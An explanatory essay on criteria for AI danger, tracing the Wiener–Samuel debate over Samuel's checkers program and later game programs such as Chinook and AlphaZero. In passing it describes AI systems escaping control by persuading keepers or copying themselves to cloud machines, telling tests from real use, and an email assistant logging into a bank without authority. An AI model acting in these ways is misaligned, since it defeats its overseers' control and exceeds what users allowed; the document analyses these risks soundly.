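# What makes an AI system dangerous: capability beyond its designers' intent, intent, or autonomy

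## What it means to call an AI system dangerous

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer programs and machines that do tasks for which people normally need intelligence, such as playing chess, writing text or driving a car. Some of these systems could do serious harm and many could not, and researchers have disagreed for more than sixty years about what makes a system dangerous. The dispute centers on three criteria. The first is capability beyond the designers' intent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in 1960 that machines can surpass their makers' limits and become dangerous by doing so. The second is the intent of the designer, the user or the system itself. The third is autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human direction, approval or supervision.

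Writers in this dispute use the same words to mean different things. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 published frameworks and found that writers use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. A "privacy" risk, for example, can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government watches its citizens. The meanings of "dangerous", "intended" and "autonomous" vary at least as much.

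### Hazard and risk

Specialists in natural disasters distinguish hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which everyday talk of danger does not separate. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats disaster risk as a function of all three. A flood is a hazard, and the people and houses in its path are the exposure. Vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to harm, which PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* traces to physical, social, economic and environmental factors, such as weak walls or a lack of money to move away. The same flood in an empty valley is still a hazard, but it poses hardly any risk.

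*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) applies the scheme to AI. A hazard is an attribute of the system that might make it intrinsically dangerous, exposure is the context in which people deploy it, and vulnerability depends on how well people have prepared to avoid or limit the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "hazard" more loosely, for any event or activity that could cause harm, and defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The narrower use is more helpful for asking what makes a system dangerous, so here a hazard is a property of a system that could cause harm in some setting. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm is, given the hazard, the setting and the safeguards.

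The same AI system can be much riskier in one setting than in another. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a setting that affect whether people can keep control of an AI system: how critical the surrounding processes are (those of a power grid or a bank, for example), what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computing could start new machines or copy itself onto them. A customer service chatbot lacks those opportunities, even if it runs the same model.

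"Dangerous", like "poisonous" or "fragile", describes what a thing could do under certain conditions. A sealed bottle of poison is dangerous even if nobody has drunk from it. For the same reason, an AI system's past record is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *On Defining “Killer AI”* (Summers and Coronado, 2023) recounts an experiment in which a researcher took an AI system that searches for new medicines and set it to look for toxic compounds. In six hours it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The system only wrote a list, so it would count as harmless if judged by the injuries it had caused.

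To call an AI system dangerous is to say that it could do serious harm in settings where people use it or plausibly would, with the safeguards they would plausibly have. The definition needs these limits because almost any object could hurt someone in a contrived setting. Much disagreement about particular systems is about which settings are plausible.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

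In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, or behavioural tendencies. A model is capable of a task if it would usually succeed when it tried. A model may be able to teach someone to make a biological weapon but decline whenever anyone asks.

For a machine, "tried" means in practice that somebody has set the system up and prompted it well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A clumsy prompt can cause poor performance, so a failed test is weak evidence that the capability is missing.

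The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from item response theory, the mathematics that psychologists use to estimate a person's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's level of capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more capability always raises it. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so the authors multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

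P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper ends of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. One example in the paper offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system goes for the $500, and one that is even slightly too averse to risk takes the $10. The suitable band in the paper is −3 to 1, on a scale where positive numbers mean aversion to risk and negative numbers mean a taste for it. A risk-neutral system falls inside the band and will usually pick the 50% chance of $30, which pays the most on average.

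Romero-Alvarado and colleagues raised and lowered certain tendencies in six families of language models. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. The tendencies were mild, such as preferring red to blue or answering questions beyond one's knowledge, and the researchers deliberately kept the questions easy. The result supports the idea that propensity is measurable and distinct from capability. It provides little evidence of how well anyone can measure a propensity to do harm, although *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since extended the method to further traits.

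Bengio and colleagues note that an AI system with the abilities it would need to escape human control must also have a propensity to use them against people's intentions before anything goes wrong, unless someone directs it to do so. A person's intent can therefore make such a system dangerous even without that propensity, provided the person can get past its refusals.

### Two ways to define the danger

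The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "artificial intelligence hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). It covers computer-related risks in which the threat comes "primarily from the cognitive sophistication of the program". The contrast is with the program's actuators, meaning the motors, arms or weapons through which it acts on the world. Bostrom sets a "robot hazard" beside it, where the physical equipment supplies the danger, as with a self-driving vehicle that carries missiles and can launch them on its own initiative. (Both terms name classes of risk, where the vocabulary above would speak of hazards.)

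Bostrom's definition concerns only the actuators that a system has at the start, not those it might gain later. A system far more intelligent than people, able only to exchange text with its keepers, might persuade them to release it or hack its way out, and then gain control of machinery. Bostrom thought that an AI would have to be very advanced to pose a significant threat this way, and that the threat would also depend on its goals. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the definition and classifies the causes that might make a system hazardous. He warns that even a benign, properly designed system could pose significant risk through its superior intelligence, speed and complexity.

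Summers and Coronado define a "Killer AI" by its outcome, as any AI system that, "either by design or by circumstance", directly leads to physical harm or death. The definition requires neither intelligence nor intent, so it includes both an autonomous weapon and a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian.

The word "directly" is difficult to apply because software that only produces text or recommendations needs someone else to do the damage. Summers and Coronado propose counting "reactions", the separate human decisions that must follow the output before anyone gets hurt. The list of toxic compounds needs two, because somebody has to make the chemical and somebody has to release it. The system bears direct responsibility if the count falls below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the possible harm through four grades, from injury to one or a few people up to death for many. Summers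 and Coronado give no numbers and leave each case to a panel of developers, academics and legislators. Oddly, a long causal chain counts as direct under their rule when the possible harm is large enough, so "directly" depends on the stakes as well as on causation. The restriction to physical harm is also open to challenge. *Risk of What?* (2025) argues that AI safety work should include non-physical harms.

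The two definitions classify some simple cases differently. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian is a Killer AI, but the threat comes mostly from a heavy object moving fast, so in Bostrom's terms it is closer to a robot hazard. A highly intelligent system that has only exchanged text with its keepers could be a grave artificial intelligence hazard without having harmed anyone. A definition by outcome is easier to apply after an accident. Bostrom's approach is more useful for deciding whether to release a system, because that decision requires knowing where harm might come from, though it leaves open how much sophistication is too much.

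### The senses of the three criteria

"Capability beyond the designers' intent" has three meanings. A system surpasses its makers when it performs a task better than they can, as pocket calculators are designed to do at arithmetic. An unforeseen capability is an ability, or a level of ability, that the designers did not expect. Bengio and colleagues use "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. An unwanted capability is one that the designers meant the system not to have, such as skill at planning a chemical attack. An unwanted capability may be foreseen, as when a company expects its next model to know more about toxins but wishes it wouldn't, and an unforeseen one may be welcome, such as the ability to translate a language nobody had in mind.

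An out-of-scope action is something a system does without the authority to do it, so it is a matter of conduct rather than capability. Suppose someone lets an AI assistant sort her email, and the assistant uses a password it finds there to log in to her bank. Logging in takes no remarkable ability, and the designers may have wanted the assistant to have every ability involved, but nobody authorised it to log in.

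Intent can belong to the designers, who may build a weapon on purpose, or to the user. Summers and Coronado point out that somebody could send a bomb in a self-driving car whose makers wanted only to move passengers. Whether a system itself can have intent is more contested, but it can in a modest sense that requires neither consciousness nor malice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavioural tendencies. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether a human or an AI system causes it.

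Autonomy can mean acting unsupervised or choosing one's own goals. A heart pacemaker acts without supervision but does not choose its purpose. A research program might propose its own projects but start none of them until a scientist approves. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight. This definition describes the absence of supervision, and the goals may still come from a person. Some writers group several such features under one label, as Matteucci and colleagues do with "Property X", which combines agency, planning and strategic awareness.

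### Four tests for a criterion

A criterion is necessary for danger if every dangerous system meets it, and sufficient if every system that meets it is dangerous. A single counterexample refutes either claim. A harmless system counts against sufficiency only if its setting is plausible, since even a powerful system may harm nobody on a disconnected computer in a locked room. A criterion that is neither necessary nor sufficient can still be useful. Smoking is neither for lung cancer, but it is still a very good reason to worry about the disease. Bengio and colleagues call this weaker kind of criterion a risk factor, meaning a property or condition that can raise the likelihood or severity of harm.

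Danger also comes in degrees, and Yampolskiy places most AI systems somewhere in the middle of the range. A useful criterion should therefore come in degrees too, with higher degrees meaning more danger. Propensities don't always meet this requirement, since a medical system may kill patients if it is either too ready or too reluctant to recommend surgery.

The last requirement for a criterion is that someone can check it before harm occurs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is absent. Tendencies are even harder to test for. Many tests describe a situation to a language model in a few lines and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object that these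 answers may not predict how the same model would behave as an agent, when it has tools, works through a long stream of emails and files, and can take real actions. They call their evidence for this preliminary. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results harder to rely on.

Some senses of "capability beyond its designers' intent" are easier to test for than others. A match will show whether a program outplays its makers. But nobody can list every unforeseen ability to look for, and the maker of a public product cannot know what every user will want from it.

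### One chess engine, nine answers

An ordinary chess engine, the kind that runs on a laptop and suggests moves, shows how far the senses diverge.

| Sense | Does it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Surpasses its makers | Yes | It beats the people who wrote it |
| Unforeseen capability | Mostly no | They set out to build a strong player, though single moves may surprise them |
| Unwanted capability | No | It can do nothing that they meant to rule out |
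| Out-of-scope action | No | It returns a move when someone asks for one |
| Designers intend harm | No | They want a strong opponent and a tool for analysis |
| User intends harm | Depends on the user | A cheat can consult it during a tournament |
| System has an aim | Yes, in the modest sense | "It is trying to win" predicts its moves well |
| Acts unsupervised | Yes, within a game | Nobody approves each move |
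| Chooses its own goals | No | Its programmers fixed the goal |

A chess engine plays better than its designers, has an aim, and acts unsupervised, so it satisfies one sense of each criterion, yet it is practically harmless. On these readings, even all three criteria together are not sufficient for danger. The engine is safe because its skill is limited to chess and its only output is a move. If it were connected to a robotic arm strong enough to break a finger, it would become part of a robot hazard, even with the chess program unchanged.

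To show that a criterion is not necessary for danger, we need a dangerous system that lacks it. The engine is not such a system, so it cannot show whether any of the criteria is necessary. The search program that listed 40,000 compounds is a dangerous system that lacks autonomy in one sense, because a researcher chose its goal. This did not make the list any less dangerous.

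## The checkers program and the dispute between Wiener and Samuel

The program Wiener and Samuel argued about was far weaker than the chess engine on an ordinary laptop. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked for some years in his spare time on programs that could learn to play checkers. He finished the first one in 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. His paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reports that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program. In 1960, Wiener based a warning on that result, and Samuel rejected the warning in print four months later.

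### How the program chose a move

Checkers has simple rules and a clear goal, but no computer of the time could solve it. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries for a machine that made three choices every billionth of a second. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it reached, and used those scores to pick a move.

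The score was a weighted sum:

S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature of the position that compares the two sides, such as how many more moves one side has available than the other. Each w is a weight that sets how much its feature counts. Samuel drew up the list of features himself. Many were loosely connected to ideas that checkers experts use, and he had found others more or less by accident. He treated the advantage in pieces as a separate feature and fixed its value by hand, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces.

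A higher score meant a better position for the program. Since the opponent would try to keep it from the best positions, the program chose its moves on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply with the lowest score, a procedure called minimax. Suppose that the two sides are level on pieces and that the score depends only on mobility, with a weight of 4, and control of the center, with a weight of 1. The program looks ahead by one move and one reply.

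| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Mobility | Center | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | +2 | +1 | 9 |
| A | Second | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B | First | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | Second | +1 | +2 | 6 |

If the program plays A, the opponent would choose the second reply, so A is worth −1. If it plays B, the opponent would choose the first reply, so B is worth 4. The program therefore plays B, even though the highest score in the table is for a reply to A. The position where the search began then gets a "backed-up" score of 4.

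The real program searched further than this. It looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and kept searching while captures were pending, up to a maximum of 20 moves. Samuel usually limited it to about 30 seconds a move.

### How the weights changed

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games with the scores it had calculated by searching three moves ahead. When a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played openings well and recognized most won and lost endings early, but its middle game barely improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

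The other kind, which he called generalization, changed the weights themselves, and this is the kind that matters for the dispute. The difficulty was finding something to correct the weights against. No expert marked the program's moves, so the only measure of a position was the same weighted sum that needed improving. Samuel's solution was to rely on the search. A score backed up from several moves ahead takes in more of the actual game than a score read straight off the board, so it should be the better estimate of the two, even if the weights are poor. The program saved its score for the position at each turn and, one turn later, compared it with the new backed-up score. Samuel called the difference delta:

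delta = later backed-up score − earlier score

A positive delta suggests that the program had underrated its position, and a negative delta suggests that it had overrated it.

Suppose that one turn before the search in the table, the program was ahead by 3 in mobility and behind by 2 in the center. It scored that position at 4 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 10. The search now gives 4, so delta is 4 − 10 = −6, and the earlier position was worse than its score indicated. Mobility had wrongly raised the score, while the center had lowered it.

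Samuel did not compute the new weights directly from delta. For each feature the program kept a running correlation, C, between −1 and 1. It measured how consistently the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta. The rule for updating it was

C_new = C_old − (C_old − 1)/N if the signs agreed, and

C_new = C_old − (C_old + 1)/N if they did not.

N is roughly the number of times the program has used the feature, but Samuel set it to 16 for a feature's early turns. A starting correlation of 0.50 for mobility would then fall to 0.50 − 1.50/16, or about 0.41, and a starting correlation of 0.20 for the center would rise to 0.20 + 0.80/16, or 0.25.

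The program then set the weights from the correlations. The feature with the highest correlation received a fixed maximum weight, 4 in this example. For each other feature, the program divided the highest correlation by that feature's correlation, rounded down to a whole number n, and set the weight to the maximum divided by 2ⁿ. Before the update, the ratio was 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, so mobility counted 2² = 4 times as much as the center. The ratio is now about 1.6, so mobility counts only 2¹ = 2 times as much, and the new weights are 4 and 2. With these weights, the earlier position scores 4 × 3 + 2 × (−2) = 8, closer to the 4 that the search found. In Samuel's first tests, about 20 moves in each game caused a correction of this kind.

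The program also changed which features it used. It held 16 at a time from a list of 38, and it moved a feature that repeatedly had the lowest correlation to the bottom of the reserve list. Much of its practice came from self-play, which later game programs developed much further. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha had failed a set number of times, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case Alpha had settled on weights that no small change could improve.

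Learning never altered the piece-advantage term. Samuel pointed out that without this fixed term the program might have kept only features that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so the earlier and later scores would always agree. The sign of the term also defined the task. If Samuel had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning could only have made it better at that game.

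### How strong the program was

Samuel's best-known finding is that, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, his program could learn to play checkers better than he did. It started with the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features whose correct weights and signs he had not specified. Its skill exceeded his own but did not exceed his intent, because he wanted it to play as well as possible. He still found the rate of learning "surprisingly high".

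The evidence of the program's strength was informal. In a first series of 28 games of self-play, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and the weights swung erratically. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during games 15 to 21 agreed that it was "tricky but beatable". After Samuel modified the learning procedure to make it steadier, Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games in a new series, lost 4 and drew 6. Its openings still tended to be weak, and after 28 games it had not learned to win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel cautioned that he had not run enough games to show that the learning was completely stable.

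Its most famous success was a 1962 win against Robert Nealey, whom later accounts described as one of America's best players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the much stronger checkers program Chinook, judged that Nealey was not a top player and had lost through his own mistakes. He also thought the publicity left people with the false impression that computers had mastered checkers.

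The program's 1965 match against the world champion, W. F. Hellman, is a better measure of its strength. Hellman won all four games played by mail and drew one hurried game over the board. Samuel adds in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had recently beaten versions of the program twice. In the same paper he calls himself "not a very good checker player". It was therefore fairly easy for the program to surpass its maker, and it did so while remaining well short of the best human players.

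### Wiener's argument

Even that modest achievement was enough for Wiener's purposes. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out to refute a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody put in. People often inferred from it that a machine must always remain under its maker's control. Wiener replied that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them dangerous as well as effective. His argument can be set out in five steps:

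1. Learning machines show originality, because they find tactics and strategies that their designers did not foresee.
2. They can work faster than people can understand what they are doing.
3. People may therefore recognize a mistake too late to correct it.
4. A machine pursues the purpose that people gave it, which may differ from what they actually want.
5. A learning machine can therefore do great damage before anyone stops it.

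Wiener used the checkers program as evidence for the first step. He put its learning time at 10 to 20 hours, while Samuel put it at 8 or 10, and concluded that such machines escape "the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He conceded that they could consider only a rigid set of factors, but thought they were original in their tactics and even in how they weighted those factors.

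"Escape" is a strong word for what had happened. Samuel could no longer expect to beat his program, and he could not have predicted which weights it would settle on. But he could still read the leading weights on a printout, restore an earlier set by hand, or switch off the machine.

Wiener supported the second and third steps by arguing that, although people might eventually understand any machine they can build, they might do so only long after the machine had finished its task. A driver's car may hit the wall before he can react to what he sees. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. An off switch is likewise no use to an operator who doesn't know when to use it.

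The checkers program does little to support this part of the argument. It took half a minute to make each move, and it played on a board that anyone could inspect. Wiener was relying here on the general fact that computers do many things faster than people.

He illustrated the fourth step with two imagined cases. In the first, a learning machine decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on a war game, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. In the second, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

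The factory can ruin its owner without originality or much speed. A badly stated purpose is enough if the owner fails to check the warehouse for six months. The war machine is worse because all the premises apply at once: it has learned a strategy that nobody foresaw, it acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and its acts cannot be undone. Wiener advised being quite sure that the purpose put into such machines "is the purpose which we really desire".

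In another passage, Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He wrote that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master, and that as machines improve, the rule of machines that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted comes nearer. Unlike a factory that makes too many bottles because it follows its owner's instructions too literally, the slave in this comparison has plans of his own.

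### Samuel's reply

Samuel's refutation appeared in the same journal, *Science*, on September 16, 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage, which begins "A machine is not a genie". Wiener had used the genie of the *Arabian Nights* as one of his examples of magic that turns on the people who invoke it. Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. He names Wiener in the same sentence as the man he is contradicting, in the version quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*.

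Samuel also argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who believes otherwise, he said, must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's own program shows what a subsidiary intention might be. The goal is to win, which usually means taking pieces, and other features of the position help with that. Samuel's 1959 paper described these lesser features as measures of "intermediate goals". Nobody set exactly how much the program should value the center, but it calculated that value using Samuel's learning rule, in pursuit of Samuel's goal.

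Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes artificial intelligence as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". About two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on another of Wiener's papers. He called it level-headed, contrasted it with later ones such as the 1960 article, and wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

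Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, brought a similar view to the general public, telling readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program people give it. That is true, but less reassuring than it sounds, because people may not be able to foresee those consequences. The theorems of geometry follow logically from a handful of axioms, yet mathematicians needed centuries to find many of them.

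### Lovelace, Turing and the Lovelace test

The idea that a machine only gives back what people put into it is older than electronic computers. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often took him by surprise, and he thought people who denied this falsely assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Samuel's program, a few years later, fits that description quite well. Creative Computing (1977) gave much the same reply to the claim that computers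 do only what people tell them, saying that it is a mistake to conclude that the programmer can accurately predict how the program will behave.

Surprise is weak evidence of originality, though, because it depends on the observer. A person who is bad at addition will often be surprised by a pocket calculator's answers. Turing himself expected critics to attribute the creative act to the person who was surprised.

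Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter standard in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes the Lovelace test if it produces an output by a repeatable process rather than a hardware fluke, and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so. Samuel's program would almost certainly fail. He could not predict its choices, but he could have explained any one of them given the weights, the search tree and enough time.

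The Lovelace test measures creativity in a demanding sense, and a machine that fails it may still be dangerous. The test's three conditions set no time limit on the designer's explanation, but Wiener was worried about timing. If a machine makes a decision in a second and its designer needs a month to explain it, the machine fails the test, but the explanation comes too late to prevent any harm.

### Where the two men contradict each other

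Wiener and Samuel disagree about whether a machine can produce anything that nobody put into it, but they disagree less than they appear to, because "put in" can mean two things. If it means that everything the program does follows from its code, the rules of the game and the games it has played, Samuel is right, and Wiener's argument is compatible with that. But if it means that the programmer already had whatever knowledge the program displays, Samuel's own experiment is a counterexample. He did not know the right weights, or even all the right signs, and the program found weights that let it play better than he did.

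Samuel can fairly answer that he supplied the list of features. In 1967 he reported no progress on getting the program to generate new ones, and he counted this inability among its most glaring defects. Wiener was right that the program showed originality, but it lay in how the program weighed and combined the features Samuel had given it.

Wiener and Samuel also differ over control. Samuel insisted that a machine cannot do anything until someone has instructed it how to proceed. That was a good answer for his own program, since he understood the instructions and could change them between games, but it is a poor one for the war machine, where the danger lies in the instructions themselves.

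Samuel and Wiener mostly argue about different things when it comes to will. Samuel denied that the machine has any intent of its own. Wiener's main argument is about unforeseen strategies, speed and badly stated purposes, none of which requires a will. Give-away checkers shows how both can be right. If Samuel had reversed the sign of the piece advantage by mistake, every apparent intention of the program would still have derived from what he wrote, as he claimed. The program would also have become steadily better at something he didn't want, as Wiener feared. Similarly, a war machine that sacrifices the country to win on points has a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense.

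Samuel's reply counts against the slavery passage. If a machine's aims all come from its programmer's instructions, greater skill alone would not make it rebel, and Wiener did not explain how a checkers program could acquire any aim other than winning by playing better. But this objection concerns the system's intent and does not answer the argument about speed and misstated purposes.

The checkers program supports only the first step of Wiener's argument, that a machine can surpass its maker and find strategies he did not foresee. The program did both without endangering anyone. To show how such a machine could be dangerous, Wiener had to use cases where the machine controls something valuable, people cannot intervene in time, and the stated goal is wrong. His examples of such cases in 1960 were hypothetical.

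## How game programs come to play better than their makers

Samuel was not a strong player when his program surpassed him, but later programs beat world champions at checkers, chess and Go, which their makers could not have done. Some examine far more positions than a person can, and others learn by playing against themselves. More recently, researchers have shown that a program trained to imitate many players can also outplay those players.

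### Search

Search programs after Samuel's kept his basic design, in which the makers supply the rules and a scoring formula and minimax picks the move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that the chess engine Stockfish scored positions by features such as piece values, mobility and king safety. People chose the features and set their weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

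These programs gained much of their strength from searching further ahead. Alpha-beta pruning lets them skip most positions without changing the result. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it a score of 4. It then looks at a second move and finds a reply that would leave it with −1. It can drop the second move at once, because the opponent could hold it to −1 or less. With 35 legal moves in each position, a search eight moves deep has 35^8 final positions, or about 2.3 trillion. If the program happens to consider the best moves first, it needs to score only about 3 million of them.

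Jonathan Schaeffer's team began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. By 1992 it searched at least 19 moves ahead on average, counting each side's moves separately. It also had a database that gave the result of perfect play from every position with seven or fewer pieces. The team took its opening moves largely from published human analysis. Before the 1994 rematch, Chinook spent several months checking a much larger collection of openings, which led the team to correct several hundred positions.

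Chinook's main opponent was Marion Tinsley, who had lost only five games between 1950 and their first championship match in 1992. Tinsley won that match four games to two, with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch, the first six games were drawn before Tinsley withdrew because he was ill. Chinook took the title, becoming the first program to win a human world championship in any game. Nobody can say whether it was better than Tinsley by then. But in 1994 and 1995 it played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and 44 against commercial programs, and lost only one of them all.

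Chinook's team did not know most of what was in the database either. They wrote a program that worked out the results by brute force. Grandmaster Don Lafferty once played into an ending that he thought was a draw, but Chinook's database showed it was a win. In such positions the program played better than both its makers and its opponents, and anyone who doubted a result could check it by playing out the moves.

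Chinook's scoring formula was less reliable. About half of the bad misjudgments the team found involved a single kind of exchange, in which a player gives up one piece to capture two. Chinook's only loss in 1994 and 1995 happened because someone had written "and" instead of "or" in its code. A search program can therefore play far better than its makers and still lose because of their mistakes.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Silver and colleagues describe its design as very similar to Stockfish's. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second. Although no person could do that, its makers understood every step it took.

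This approach works only if someone can write a good scoring formula. In Go, players place stones on a large board to surround territory, and the value of a stone may become clear only a hundred moves later. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody managed to write a successful scoring formula for Go, so programs had to learn one.

### Self-play

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program written by Gerald Tesauro of IBM in the early 1990s, was an early sign that a program could learn such a formula by itself. Deep search is impractical in backgammon because the dice create so many possible continuations. TD-Gammon used a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, to estimate each side's chances from the position. The network played both sides. After every turn, the program adjusted the weights to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later one, much as Samuel's program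 used delta. At the end of the game, it adjusted them toward the actual result. Samuel's program had no such fixed reference except the value it assigned to pieces.

One version of TD-Gammon trained on about 1.5 million games and then lost to Bill Robertie, one of the world's best backgammon players, by a single point over 40 games. Tesauro had given this version some hand-designed features as well as the raw board. Expert players changed some of their opening moves after studying its choices.

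DeepMind's first Go programs also relied on people. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that the program received only the rules and the positions of the stones, and that its first moves were random.

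Its network has two outputs. One, p, gives a probability for each move, and the other, v, estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations that explored possible continuations. At every step of a simulation it chose the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the probability the network assigned to the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with the moves to which the network assigned the highest probabilities and shifts to others if those turn out badly.

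Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. The simulations find that A runs into trouble a few moves later, so they end up trying A 400 times and B 1,200 times. The program turns these counts into new probabilities, π, of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, and uses them to choose its move. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

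The first term compares the estimate v with z, the result of the game. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. In this example, the second term would fall from 0.99 to 0.56 (using natural logarithms) if the network gave A a probability of 0.25 and B a probability of 0.75. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The improved network then guides the next search, which yields better moves for the network to learn from.

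A program can improve by training on its own output because its search looks ahead. The search usually produces better move probabilities than the network gave before it. The rules of Go decide who won, so the program does not learn only from its own evaluations of positions.

The search also matters greatly after training. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. Without search, playing the move its network rated most probable, it scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

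AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues tested it against the strongest programs of the time.

| Program and game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 3 days, 4.9 million games | AlphaGo Lee | Won 100–0 |
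| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master | Won 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | Won 155, lost 6, drew 839 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, first run | Won 61% |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, so these programs almost certainly surpassed every human player. The training times are less impressive than they look, because AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to generate its practice games. AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while searching far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

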